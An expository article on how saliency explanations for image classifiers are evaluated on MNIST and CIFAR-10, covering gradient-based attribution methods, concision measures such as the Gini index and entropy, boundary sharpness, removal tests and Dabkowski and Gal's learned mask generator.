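# Evaluating saliency explanations on MNIST and CIFAR-10: sharp boundaries, concision and faithfulness

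## Saliency explanations for small images and the three criteria

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class. A saliency explanation is an attempt to account for one of those numbers by marking the pixels that supposedly mattered to it. Researchers want these markings because they can't tell from accuracy alone which parts of a picture a network depends on. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph "ship" may depend on the hull or the water.

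The pixel values are $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and the class score $S_c(x)$ is the number the network computes for class $c$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and some experiments explain the probability instead of the score. The choice matters because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses scores for this reason when generating images that maximise a class's output.

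### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains handwritten digits in grey on black, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images in both datasets are no longer hard to classify.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 remain in use in this field because their small images require little computation. Measuring a single pixel's effect on the score means changing that pixel and running the network again, so testing every pixel takes 784 runs for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image. It takes about 50,000 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most saliency methods became known. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) chose CIFAR-10 for *Sanity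 Checks for Saliency Metrics* partly because its small images let them run many experiments. Even so, changing every pixel of all 10,000 test images required too much computation for one of their measures, so they sampled 100 pixel positions.

The small format limits what a marking can show. One CIFAR-10 pixel covers about 0.1% of the image, which Tomsett and colleagues liken to a 9-by-9 patch of an ImageNet picture (0.16%). A three-pixel blur at the edge of a marked region spans almost a tenth of the picture's width. CIFAR-10 objects also tend to fill the frame, leaving little background where a misplaced mark would stand out. MNIST has plenty of background, but all of it is black, which is usually stored as zero, and this causes considerable problems discussed later.

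### Attribution maps and masks

An attribution map gives each pixel a number, positive if the pixel supposedly raised the class score and negative if it supposedly lowered it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap with positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue.

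A mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (drop) and 1 (keep). It is tested by multiplying the image by the mask, filling the gaps with something neutral, and checking whether the classifier still gives the same answer. Masks have no negative values, so they cannot show that a pixel counted against the class. Some masks are optimised separately for each image, while others come from a mask generator, a network trained to output a mask for any image in one pass. The literature uses the terms loosely, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) often uses "mask" for what is an attribution map in the sense above.

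### Four attribution methods

**The gradient map** is the oldest of the four and the simplest:

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivated its use with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel.

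Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, and whether that hurts depends on the dataset. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. In photographs, the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one. On ImageNet, they got clearer pictures when they discarded the sign.

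A well-known problem with the gradient is that it can be zero for an input that contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU is a standard network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the whole output of 1 is due to $x$.

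**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

According to Ancona and colleagues, gradient × input was first proposed to make attribution maps sharper. It does, but Smilkov and colleagues noticed that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A pixel with value zero also gets zero whatever its gradient, so if black is 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

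**Integrated gradients** goes after the blind spot. Instead of one gradient at the image, it averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. However, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ reintroduces the problem with zeros. With a black baseline, every black pixel of an MNIST digit receives an attribution of zero.

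**Guided backpropagation**, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass. Let $f$ be the output of a ReLU unit and $R$ the signal arriving at it from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $f > 0$. Guided backpropagation also requires $R > 0$, and otherwise sends back zero. This was meant to exclude signals from units that lower the activation under study. The result is no longer the gradient of any function, and they call it an "imputed version" of the gradient. Suppose a pixel $a = 1$ feeds two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, and the score is the first unit's output minus the second's. The true gradient is $2 - 1 = 1$, but guided backpropagation drops the negative branch and returns 2. Springenberg and colleagues recommended the method for its "sharper visualizations" based on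 ImageNet pictures, although most of their classification experiments were on CIFAR-10.

This work is old by the standards of machine learning, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still describes gradients as a fundamental tool for attribution.

### Three pixels

A toy case shows how far two reasonable maps can differ. Take an image of three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a classifier with the score

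$$f = 2a - c$$

Let $a = b = 1$ (white) and $c = 0$ (black). The score is 2. The gradient map is $(2, 0, -1)$. Gradient times input is $(2, 0, 0)$, and so is integrated gradients with a black baseline, because the function is linear.

Both maps correctly assign no importance to $b$, which is bright but does not affect the score. Only the gradient map shows that turning the black pixel $c$ white would cut the score from 2 to 1. Ancona and colleagues explain such differences by dividing methods into local ones, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the image, and global ones, which describe what each pixel contributed relative to a baseline. Neither map is wrong, since they measure different things, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that local and global explanations should be compared separately.

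A handwritten 3 is a 3 partly because the gaps on its left are empty, and filling them with ink would turn it into an 8. A gradient map can mark those gaps, but gradient times input gives them a value of zero when black is encoded as zero, which also tends to make its maps look cleaner. Preprocessing can change which pixels drop out. Tomsett and colleagues standardised their CIFAR-10 inputs so that the dataset mean became zero, which makes pixels of average colour drop out instead.

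### Concision, boundary sharpness and faithfulness

People who praise a saliency explanation tend to praise several qualities at once. Concision is how few pixels carry most of the importance, and boundary sharpness is how abruptly the importance changes at the edge of the marked region. Both depend only on the explanation, so computing them doesn't require access to the classifier. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier uses, so it depends on both the explanation and the classifier. An explanation that marks a single pixel picked at random is as concise as possible and has a perfectly sharp boundary, but it carries no information about the classifier.

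Raw gradient maps look noisy, with specks scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the specks might be accurate, since the network may depend on scattered pixels. But they conjecture that the gradient fluctuates meaninglessly under tiny changes to the image, and their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. They support the conjecture with a plot in which the gradient at one pixel varies widely between images that no person could tell apart. This is decent evidence that a raw gradient is unstable, but it doesn't show that the smoother map is closer to what the network uses, and they acknowledge that the sharpening could have other causes.

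The tidier map is certainly more plausible, meaning that it looks more convincing to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for a strict distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. They write about language models, but their argument also applies to image classifiers. Human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

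They also reject human-provided labels as a standard. This rules out a popular shortcut for images, which is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside. The network may also use pixels outside the box. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients marks both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it is on. If the network does use the leaf, the box test gives a faithful map a lower score.

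### Removing pixels

The usual way to test faithfulness without a human judge is to take the explanation as a prediction. If these pixels matter, then the score should fall when they go. A removal test replaces pixels with some fill value in order of claimed importance, and records how the output changes. One can also start from the least important end, where the output should hardly move. For a single pixel and a black fill, the quantity is

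$$S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

Even on the three-pixel image, this test needs some care. The score starts at 2, and these are the drops when one pixel at a time takes the fill value:

| Fill value | Drop for $a$ | Drop for $b$ | Drop for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The drops equal gradient times input exactly when the fill is black. They are proportional to the gradient map without its signs when the fill is mid-grey, and match neither map when it is white. The choice of fill therefore determines which of the two maps passes.

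Pixels also interact. If a score is the larger of two pixel values and both are 1, removing either pixel alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score to 0. Ancona and colleagues observed the same effect on real photographs, where the result of covering parts of the image depended strongly on how much they covered at a time. A heatmap cannot show these interactions. Jacovi and Goldberg write that reading a heatmap as faithful assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse.

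### Why there is no true map

Comparing each explanation with the correct one would be simpler, but nobody has the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, without anyone specifying which pixels the network should use. Saliency methods are used to find out which pixels it does use. Tomsett and colleagues tried to solve this problem by generating artificial images from known rules, but they could obtain true maps only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble what they found with more complex models and datasets.

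Even full knowledge of a function does not always determine how much credit each input should get, partly because "importance" has no single meaning until someone defines it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, attributes half to each variable. The researchers call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

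*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone solves the problem of ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, since every explanation simplifies and no method would meet a strict standard. Their position is more workable because it lets an experiment provide some evidence of faithfulness without having to prove it. But it still requires a way to measure faithfulness, and the existing measures are only proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which is also about language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which different proxies rest on different assumptions.

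Removal tests rely on the questionable assumption that the classifier behaves normally on altered images. An image of a frog with a hundred pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier's score for "frog" may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of altering the image, faults in the network, and faults in the attribution method.

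## How concision and boundary sharpness are measured

Researchers measure concision with several formulas, some of which come from economics and signal processing. They agree much less on how to measure boundary sharpness.

### The share of non-zero pixels

The simplest measure of concision is the share of pixels with a non-zero attribution. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) measures complexity by the number of non-zero attributions, so a lower number means a more concise explanation.

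Counting nonzero pixels works well for a mask of zeros and ones but badly for most attribution maps, because a network's gradient at a pixel is rarely exactly zero, and a pixel with a value of one millionth counts as much as the strongest pixel in the map. Ignoring values below some threshold helps, but then the result depends on the threshold.

### The Gini index

The Gini index takes the size of the values into account. Economists use it to measure inequality of wealth, and here it measures how unequally the importance is distributed over the pixels. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of an attribution map, so positive and negative importance count alike. Sort the $d$ absolute values from smallest to largest and call them $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(d)}$. Then

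$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_j v_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d - k + \tfrac12}{d}$$

The first fraction is a pixel's share of the total importance. The second is a weight that falls from nearly 1 for the weakest pixel to nearly 0 for the strongest. With four pixels, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. If all four pixels are equally important, each has a share of 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.5, and the index is 0. If two pixels share all the importance equally, the sum is 0.25 and the index is 0.5. If one pixel has all the importance, the sum is 0.125 and the index is 0.75.

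The maximum is therefore $1 - 1/d$, which is about 0.999 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chalasani and colleagues give it as 1.0, a negligible difference for images of this size. A second error is more likely to mislead anyone reproducing their numbers. They describe a definition based on the area under a curve of cumulative importance as equivalent to the formula, but it gives half the formula's value.

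The usual justification for the Gini index comes from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which compared common measures of sparsity against six criteria and found that only the Gini index met all of them. The Hoyer measure also meets all six when the number of values is fixed, as it is for images of one size.

One of the criteria, as *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) summarises it, is that adding new values of minimal size should increase sparsity. That is reasonable for a signal, but it causes trouble for images with black backgrounds. If the importance is spread evenly over a share $s$ of the pixels and the rest have none, the Gini index is

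$$G = 1 - s$$

To see why, let $m = sd$ be the number of important pixels. Each has a share of $1/m$, and the weights of the $m$ strongest pixels add up to $m^2/2d$, so the weighted sum is $m/2d$, or $s/2$.

If the ink of an MNIST digit covers a fifth of the image, a map that copies the digit, marking every inked pixel equally, has a Gini index of 0.8. Making this map doesn't require a classifier. Padding the image with black from 28 by 28 to 32 by 32 pixels raises the index to 0.85, although the map still marks the same pixels.

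The same thing happens with real attribution methods. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline assign zero attribution to black pixels, so their Gini index on this digit is at least 0.8 for any classifier, including an untrained one. Uneven attribution among the inked pixels can only raise it. Chalasani and colleagues recognise that MNIST's black pixels can give even an ordinarily trained network a high score, and they compare networks by the difference in their Gini indices. This is the right approach, but the differences need to be judged against the narrow range of possible scores. The average improvement of 0.06 they report on MNIST is almost a third of the distance between 0.8 and the maximum.

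CIFAR-10 images are in colour, so each pixel has three values. One can compute the Gini index over all 3,072 values or first combine the channels into 1,024 pixel values. Suppose a map gives equal importance to the red channel of every pixel and none to green and blue. The index is 0.67 over the separate values, because a third of them have all the importance, but 0 over the combined pixels, which are all equally important. Gini indices from different experiments are comparable only if the researchers treated colour the same way.

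### Entropy

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. They first normalise the map by dividing each absolute value by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The entropy $H$ is 0 if one pixel has all the importance and $\ln d$ if every pixel has the same amount. Bhatt and colleagues call it "complexity" and want it to be low, because an explanation involving every feature may be faithful but too difficult for the user to understand. The measure is still in use. For instance, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies it to tables instead of images.

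Entropy and the Gini index can give very different impressions of the same map. Importance spread evenly over $m$ pixels has an entropy of $\ln m$. For the copied digit, with about 157 inked pixels, this is 5.06, which is 76% of the maximum of 6.66 for an MNIST image. The map therefore seems complex by its entropy but concise by its Gini index of 0.8. The measures differ because the logarithm compresses the differences between large numbers of pixels, so entropy is low only when very few pixels have nearly all the importance.

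The effect is stronger for larger images. In a demonstration notebook for Quantus, an open-source toolkit for scoring explanations, gradient maps for ImageNet photographs have entropies between 10.34 and 10.57, out of a maximum of 10.82, and Gini indices between 0.39 and 0.50. Neither scale has a natural threshold for concision. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) says that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

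### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Martínez also propose effective complexity, which, unlike the measures so far, involves the classifier. They rank the pixels by claimed importance, hold the top $k$ at their actual values, let the others vary, and compute the average error in the classifier's output. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ that keeps this error within a chosen tolerance.

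The three-pixel classifier $f = 2a - c$, with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, shows how effective complexity differs from a count of non-zero pixels. Let the free pixels take random values between 0 and 1, and let the error be the squared change in the score. Holding only $a$ gives an average error of 1/3, because $c$ can still vary. This is within a tolerance of 0.5, so the effective complexity is 1. If the tolerance is 0.1, $c$ must be held as well, and the effective complexity is 2.

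The gradient map $(2, 0, -1)$ ranks $c$ second by absolute value, so its effective complexity at the stricter tolerance is 2. Gradient times input gives $(2, 0, 0)$, which leaves $b$ and $c$ tied. If $b$ is ranked first of the two, all three pixels are needed to keep the error within the tolerance, and the effective complexity is 3. Gradient times input can therefore have the higher effective complexity despite having fewer non-zero pixels, because it gives zero to $c$, which affects the score.

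Effective complexity is therefore partly a test of faithfulness. It also shares a weakness of removal tests, since the result depends on which values the free pixels take. A poorly chosen tolerance can also make the number useless. Quantus has a function of the same name with an adjustable threshold. In the demonstration notebook, the threshold is 0.00001, and the function returns 50,176, the total number of pixels in the image, for 19 of 20 ImageNet maps and 50,175 for the other.

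### Shuffling the pixels

The Gini index is calculated from sorted values, so it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Randomly shuffling the 784 values in the attribution map of a handwritten 3 makes it look like static, but the Gini index, the entropy and the share of non-zero pixels all stay the same. A high concision score is therefore no evidence that the map is coherent or marks the right pixels.

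*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) studies how well brain scans can predict the internal representations of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It compares attribution maps on natural photographs for standard CLIP and for versions trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image. The entropy of the whole map was high for every version and did not distinguish them. The researchers then shrank the maps by max pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its largest value. As the blocks grew, the entropy fell for the specially trained versions but stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP. The Gini index showed similar trends.

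Pooling helps the Gini index distinguish a coherent region from scattered pixels. Without pooling, an 8-by-8 square of equally important pixels in an MNIST image has an index of $1 - 64/784$, or 0.92, and so do 64 equally important pixels scattered over the image. Pooling in 4-by-4 blocks leaves 49 blocks. If the square lines up with the blocks, it fills four of them and its index is still 0.92. Randomly scattered pixels would fall in about 37 blocks, which lowers the index to about 0.25. However, a square in an empty corner of the image scores as well as one on the digit.

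### Squaring the map

Raising a map's values to a power can also make it more concise without changing how its pixels are ranked. The four-pixel map $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$ has a Gini index of 0.25. Squaring every value gives $(0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16)$ and raises the index to 0.42. Raising the original values to the tenth power brings it to 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four pixels. All three maps rank the pixels in the same order, so any removal test that uses only the order gives them the same result.

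In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) criticise two popular removal tests for using only the ranking of saliency values and ignoring the values themselves. The deletion test masks the image step by step, starting with the most important areas, and measures the area under the curve of the class score. A lower area is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important areas first, so a higher area is better. Gomez and colleagues rescaled the values of a saliency map for a bird photograph to make it look increasingly focused. The four versions they show look very different but have the same deletion and insertion scores, because rescaling did not change the ranking.

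They propose a sparsity measure to go with these tests. It first rescales the map $S$ so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and then divides the maximum by the mean:

$$S' = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{S'_{\text{mean}}}$$

On the four-pixel maps, it compares with the other measures as follows:

| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Sparsity (Gomez and colleagues) |
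|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal pixels | 0 | 1.39 | undefined |
| Two equal pixels | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| One pixel | 0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2 |
| The same map squared | 0.42 | 1.08 | 2.31 |

The new measure does change with squaring, but it does not distinguish the second map from the fourth, which the Gini index and entropy clearly separate. It also handles negative values poorly. Rescaling turns the map $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$ into $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 1)$, which gives the two pixels that had no importance half of the maximum.

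Gomez and colleagues tested several methods on a dataset of bird photographs. Among five common methods applied to the same network, Ablation-CAM gave the sparsest maps, but Grad-CAM++ did best on deletion and Score-CAM on insertion. BR-NPA, a network with a built-in attention mechanism, had the best overall scores on all three measures. Because BR-NPA is a different network, not just another way of explaining the same one, its scores don't establish that sparser maps are more faithful.

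Gomez and colleagues also suggest testing the values themselves by correlating them with the changes in the class score as areas of the image are masked or restored. Squaring a map can change this correlation, so the correlation could help decide whether the original or the squared version is closer to what the classifier does. In their experiments, the correlations were between 0.10 and 0.57 for masking and close to zero for restoring a blurred image. These results give little reason to trust the exact values in a map, or a concision score that depends on them. They leave open whether sparse maps are easier for people to understand and call for user studies to find out.

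### Boundary sharpness

Total variation is the most obvious candidate for measuring edges. It adds up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels of a map $m$:

$$TV(m) = \sum_{i,j} |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}|$$

Researchers also use total variation as a penalty when training masks. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals the length of the boundary in pixel sides, excluding any part along the image border. The 8-by-8 square has a total variation of 32, while 64 isolated pixels away from the border have a total variation of 256. Total variation can therefore distinguish two masks that have the same Gini index, and it is a reasonably good measure of coherence.

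It doesn't measure sharpness, though. An edge that rises from 0 to 1 in a single step has a total variation of 1, and so does one that rises gradually over several pixels. Two other measures come closer. One is the share of intermediate values, meaning the pixels of a mask that are neither fully kept nor fully dropped. The other is the slope at the edge of the region, for which one can take the largest step between neighbouring pixels. Here is how they work on a row of five pixels that crosses an edge:

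| Row of pixels | Total variation | Share of intermediate values | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.25 |
| The second row squared | 1 | 60% | 0.44 |

Both measures distinguish the abrupt edge from the gradual one, but they have problems. A mask that is 0.5 everywhere consists entirely of intermediate values, even though it has no edge. Random black and white specks count as perfectly sharp because they have no intermediate values. The slope depends on how the map is scaled, and squaring the map makes the slope steeper and also raises the Gini index. Setting every value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0 gives any mask with an edge the best possible score on both measures without adding information about the classifier.

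MNIST poses a further problem because its digits have fairly abrupt edges. A saliency map that copies a digit also copies these edges, so a steep slope in the map may reflect only the handwriting.

The Quantus notebook, whose log dates from December 2022, lists 35 metrics in six groups, but none measures sharpness, edges or total variation. Its "Complexity" group contains the Gini index (under the name "Sparseness"), the entropy measure and effective complexity. As a map becomes more concise, the Gini index goes up and the other two go down. A standard measure of sharpness may exist elsewhere, but researchers who call an explanation sharp are often describing how it looks, as Springenberg and colleagues were with guided backpropagation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* likewise describes smoothed gradient maps as "visually sharper" and less complex.

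The claim that smoothing lowers complexity is poorly supported when complexity means a low Gini index. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the sparseness of smoothed maps on ImageNet, following Chalasani and colleagues. Raw gradients scored 0.559 and SmoothGrad 0.520. NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, scored slightly higher than raw gradients at 0.566, but FusionGrad, which adds noise to both, scored only 0.328. A plausible reason is that averaging over noisy images spreads importance to neighbouring pixels, which removes specks but also reduces the contrast between strong and weak pixels. The smoothed map may well look tidier to a person, even though it is less sparse.

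## Learned masks judged by eye

Concision and smoothness can be training goals as well as measures. Researchers who train a mask generator usually penalize both large and ragged masks, so the masks are compact partly because of these penalties. Whether the classifier depends on the marked region is a separate question, which two pairs of researchers answered on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mainly by looking at examples. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call their generator's masks "easily interpretable, sharp, and free of artifacts". Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, claim even sharper boundaries for their method, NICE.

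### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal define saliency in two ways. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region is tiny and contains only parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is more than 90% confident that it is a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for every seal.

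Two toy classifiers show why the regions differ. Each computes its score from two pixels, both with value 1. If the score is the larger value, either pixel alone is sufficient, but both must be removed to destroy the score. If the score is the smaller value, only the pair is sufficient, and removing either pixel destroys the score. With the first classifier, a mask that marks one pixel as the smallest sufficient region doesn't show that the other pixel would also be sufficient.

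Dabkowski and Gal look for a single mask such that keeping the marked region preserves the class and removing it destroys the class. For both toy classifiers, that mask contains both pixels.

### Introduced evidence

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can also be evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which looks like grass and may raise the predicted probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

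A mask can also introduce evidence through its own pattern, even when the fill is neutral. A mask value of 0.98 on a black fill darkens a pixel by 2%, which nobody would notice, but many such changes can add up. For example, suppose a linear classifier sees a grey image of 1,024 pixels, all with the value 0.5, and gives half of them a weight of 0.1 and the other half −0.1. Erasing one pixel with a positive weight lowers the score by 0.05. Darkening all 512 pixels with positive weights by 2% lowers it by 0.51, about as much as erasing ten of them, although each changes by only 0.01.

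Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat" until they apply a mask whose effect is almost invisible. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The mask destroys the prediction, so it fits the definition of a destroying region, but it is useless as an explanation.

Their main defence is to blend the image $X$ with an alternative image $A$:

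$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where the mask $M$ is 1 and is replaced by the pixel from $A$ where $M$ is 0. During training, $A$ is chosen at random, and is a strongly blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half. This makes it harder for the generator to learn a pattern that exploits one fill. Neither fill is perfect. For example, blurring a seashore or a mountain range leaves much of the evidence in place.

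### The four-term objective

For a chosen class, let $p_{\text{keep}}$ be its probability on $\Phi(X, M)$, which keeps the marked region, and $p_{\text{drop}}$ its probability on $\Phi(X, 1 - M)$, which removes that region. Dabkowski and Gal train the generator to minimise

$$\lambda_1\, TV + \lambda_2\, AV - \log p_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{drop}}^{\lambda_4}$$

The first term penalises total variation, which discourages specks and adversarial patterns. It sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, not the absolute differences. An edge that rises from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, but the same rise spread over four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The term therefore favours soft edges, even though Dabkowski and Gal want sharp masks.

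The second term is the average mask value, which penalises large regions. The third term penalises masks whose kept region is not enough for the classifier to recognise the class. It is 0.11 when the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 from the kept region, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

The fourth term inverts the mask and penalises any probability that remains after the marked region is removed. On ImageNet, its weight $\lambda_3$ is 5 and its exponent $\lambda_4$ is 0.3, so lowering the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the penalty by 0.63. Without the exponent, the reduction would be only 0.045, and training would do little to make the generator remove the last traces of the object.

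The other two published weights, $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, make no sense with the formula and seem likely to be a misprint. A mask that keeps a 16-by-16 square in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image and drops the rest would have a total-variation penalty of 640, while a mask that keeps the whole image would have an area penalty of 0.001 and no total-variation penalty. The classifier terms could not make up the difference, so the generator would learn to keep everything. Swapping the two weights gives much more reasonable combined penalties of about 2.6 for the square and 10 for the full mask.

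One can also minimise this objective separately for each image. According to Dabkowski and Gal, this usually takes more than 100 steps per image and produces masks that overfit to the image. They also say that the heavy smoothing needed to suppress adversarial patterns makes these masks blurry. Their generator needs one pass and processes over 100 ImageNet images per second. They concede that it could still learn adversarial masks in theory, but expect this to be difficult because it must handle many images.

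### Why the generator needed fake labels

The generator receives both an image and a class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog it can return a separate mask for each. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true label during training, the generator ignored the class and marked the dominant object. Training did not penalize this because the dominant object nearly always matched the label.

They solved this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases, so an empty mask has the lowest penalty when the class is false. A generator that ignores the class returns the same mask for a photograph of a frog whether the label is "frog" or "truck". That mask must either leave out the frog, even when the label is correct, or incur a penalty for the frog's area whenever the label is false. The generator can avoid both problems only by using the class.

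The fake labels train the generator to recognise whether a class is present, but it learns this from the dataset's labels, not from the classifier. Suppose a classifier identifies ships by the water around them. It may give "ship" a high probability for a photograph of a bird on a lake, and a faithful mask for "ship" would then mark the water. The training rule pushes the generator towards an empty mask instead. Dabkowski and Gal show empty masks for absent classes such as "Irish setter" and "street sign", which confirm that the generator uses the class but are poor evidence about the classifier. They acknowledge that the generator may have its own biases and suggest studying them.

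### The crop metric

To measure quality without giving adversarial patterns a chance, Dabkowski and Gal crop the image instead of masking it. They find the tightest rectangle around the whole marked region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size and record the probability $p$ of the class. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the image, the score is

$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

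Lower scores are better. A rectangle that covers a quarter of the image and gives a probability of 0.9 scores $-1.39 + 0.11 = -1.28$. The whole image at the same probability scores 0.11. The floor of 0.05 stops very small crops from producing extreme scores.

These are the average scores on ImageNet for GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier:

| Region | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
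| Gradient map | 0.451 |
| Excitation backprop, another attribution method | 0.415 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's generator | 0.318 |
| Boxes supplied with the dataset | 0.284 |

The generator clearly beats the other two methods, but the dataset's own object boxes, which do not depend on GoogLeNet, score best. A good score is evidence that the region contains the object and that the classifier can recognise the object from a crop. It doesn't show that the classifier relied on this region when it had the whole image. Most of the central box's 0.72 improvement over the whole image comes from its smaller size, since halving the area lowers the score by 0.69.

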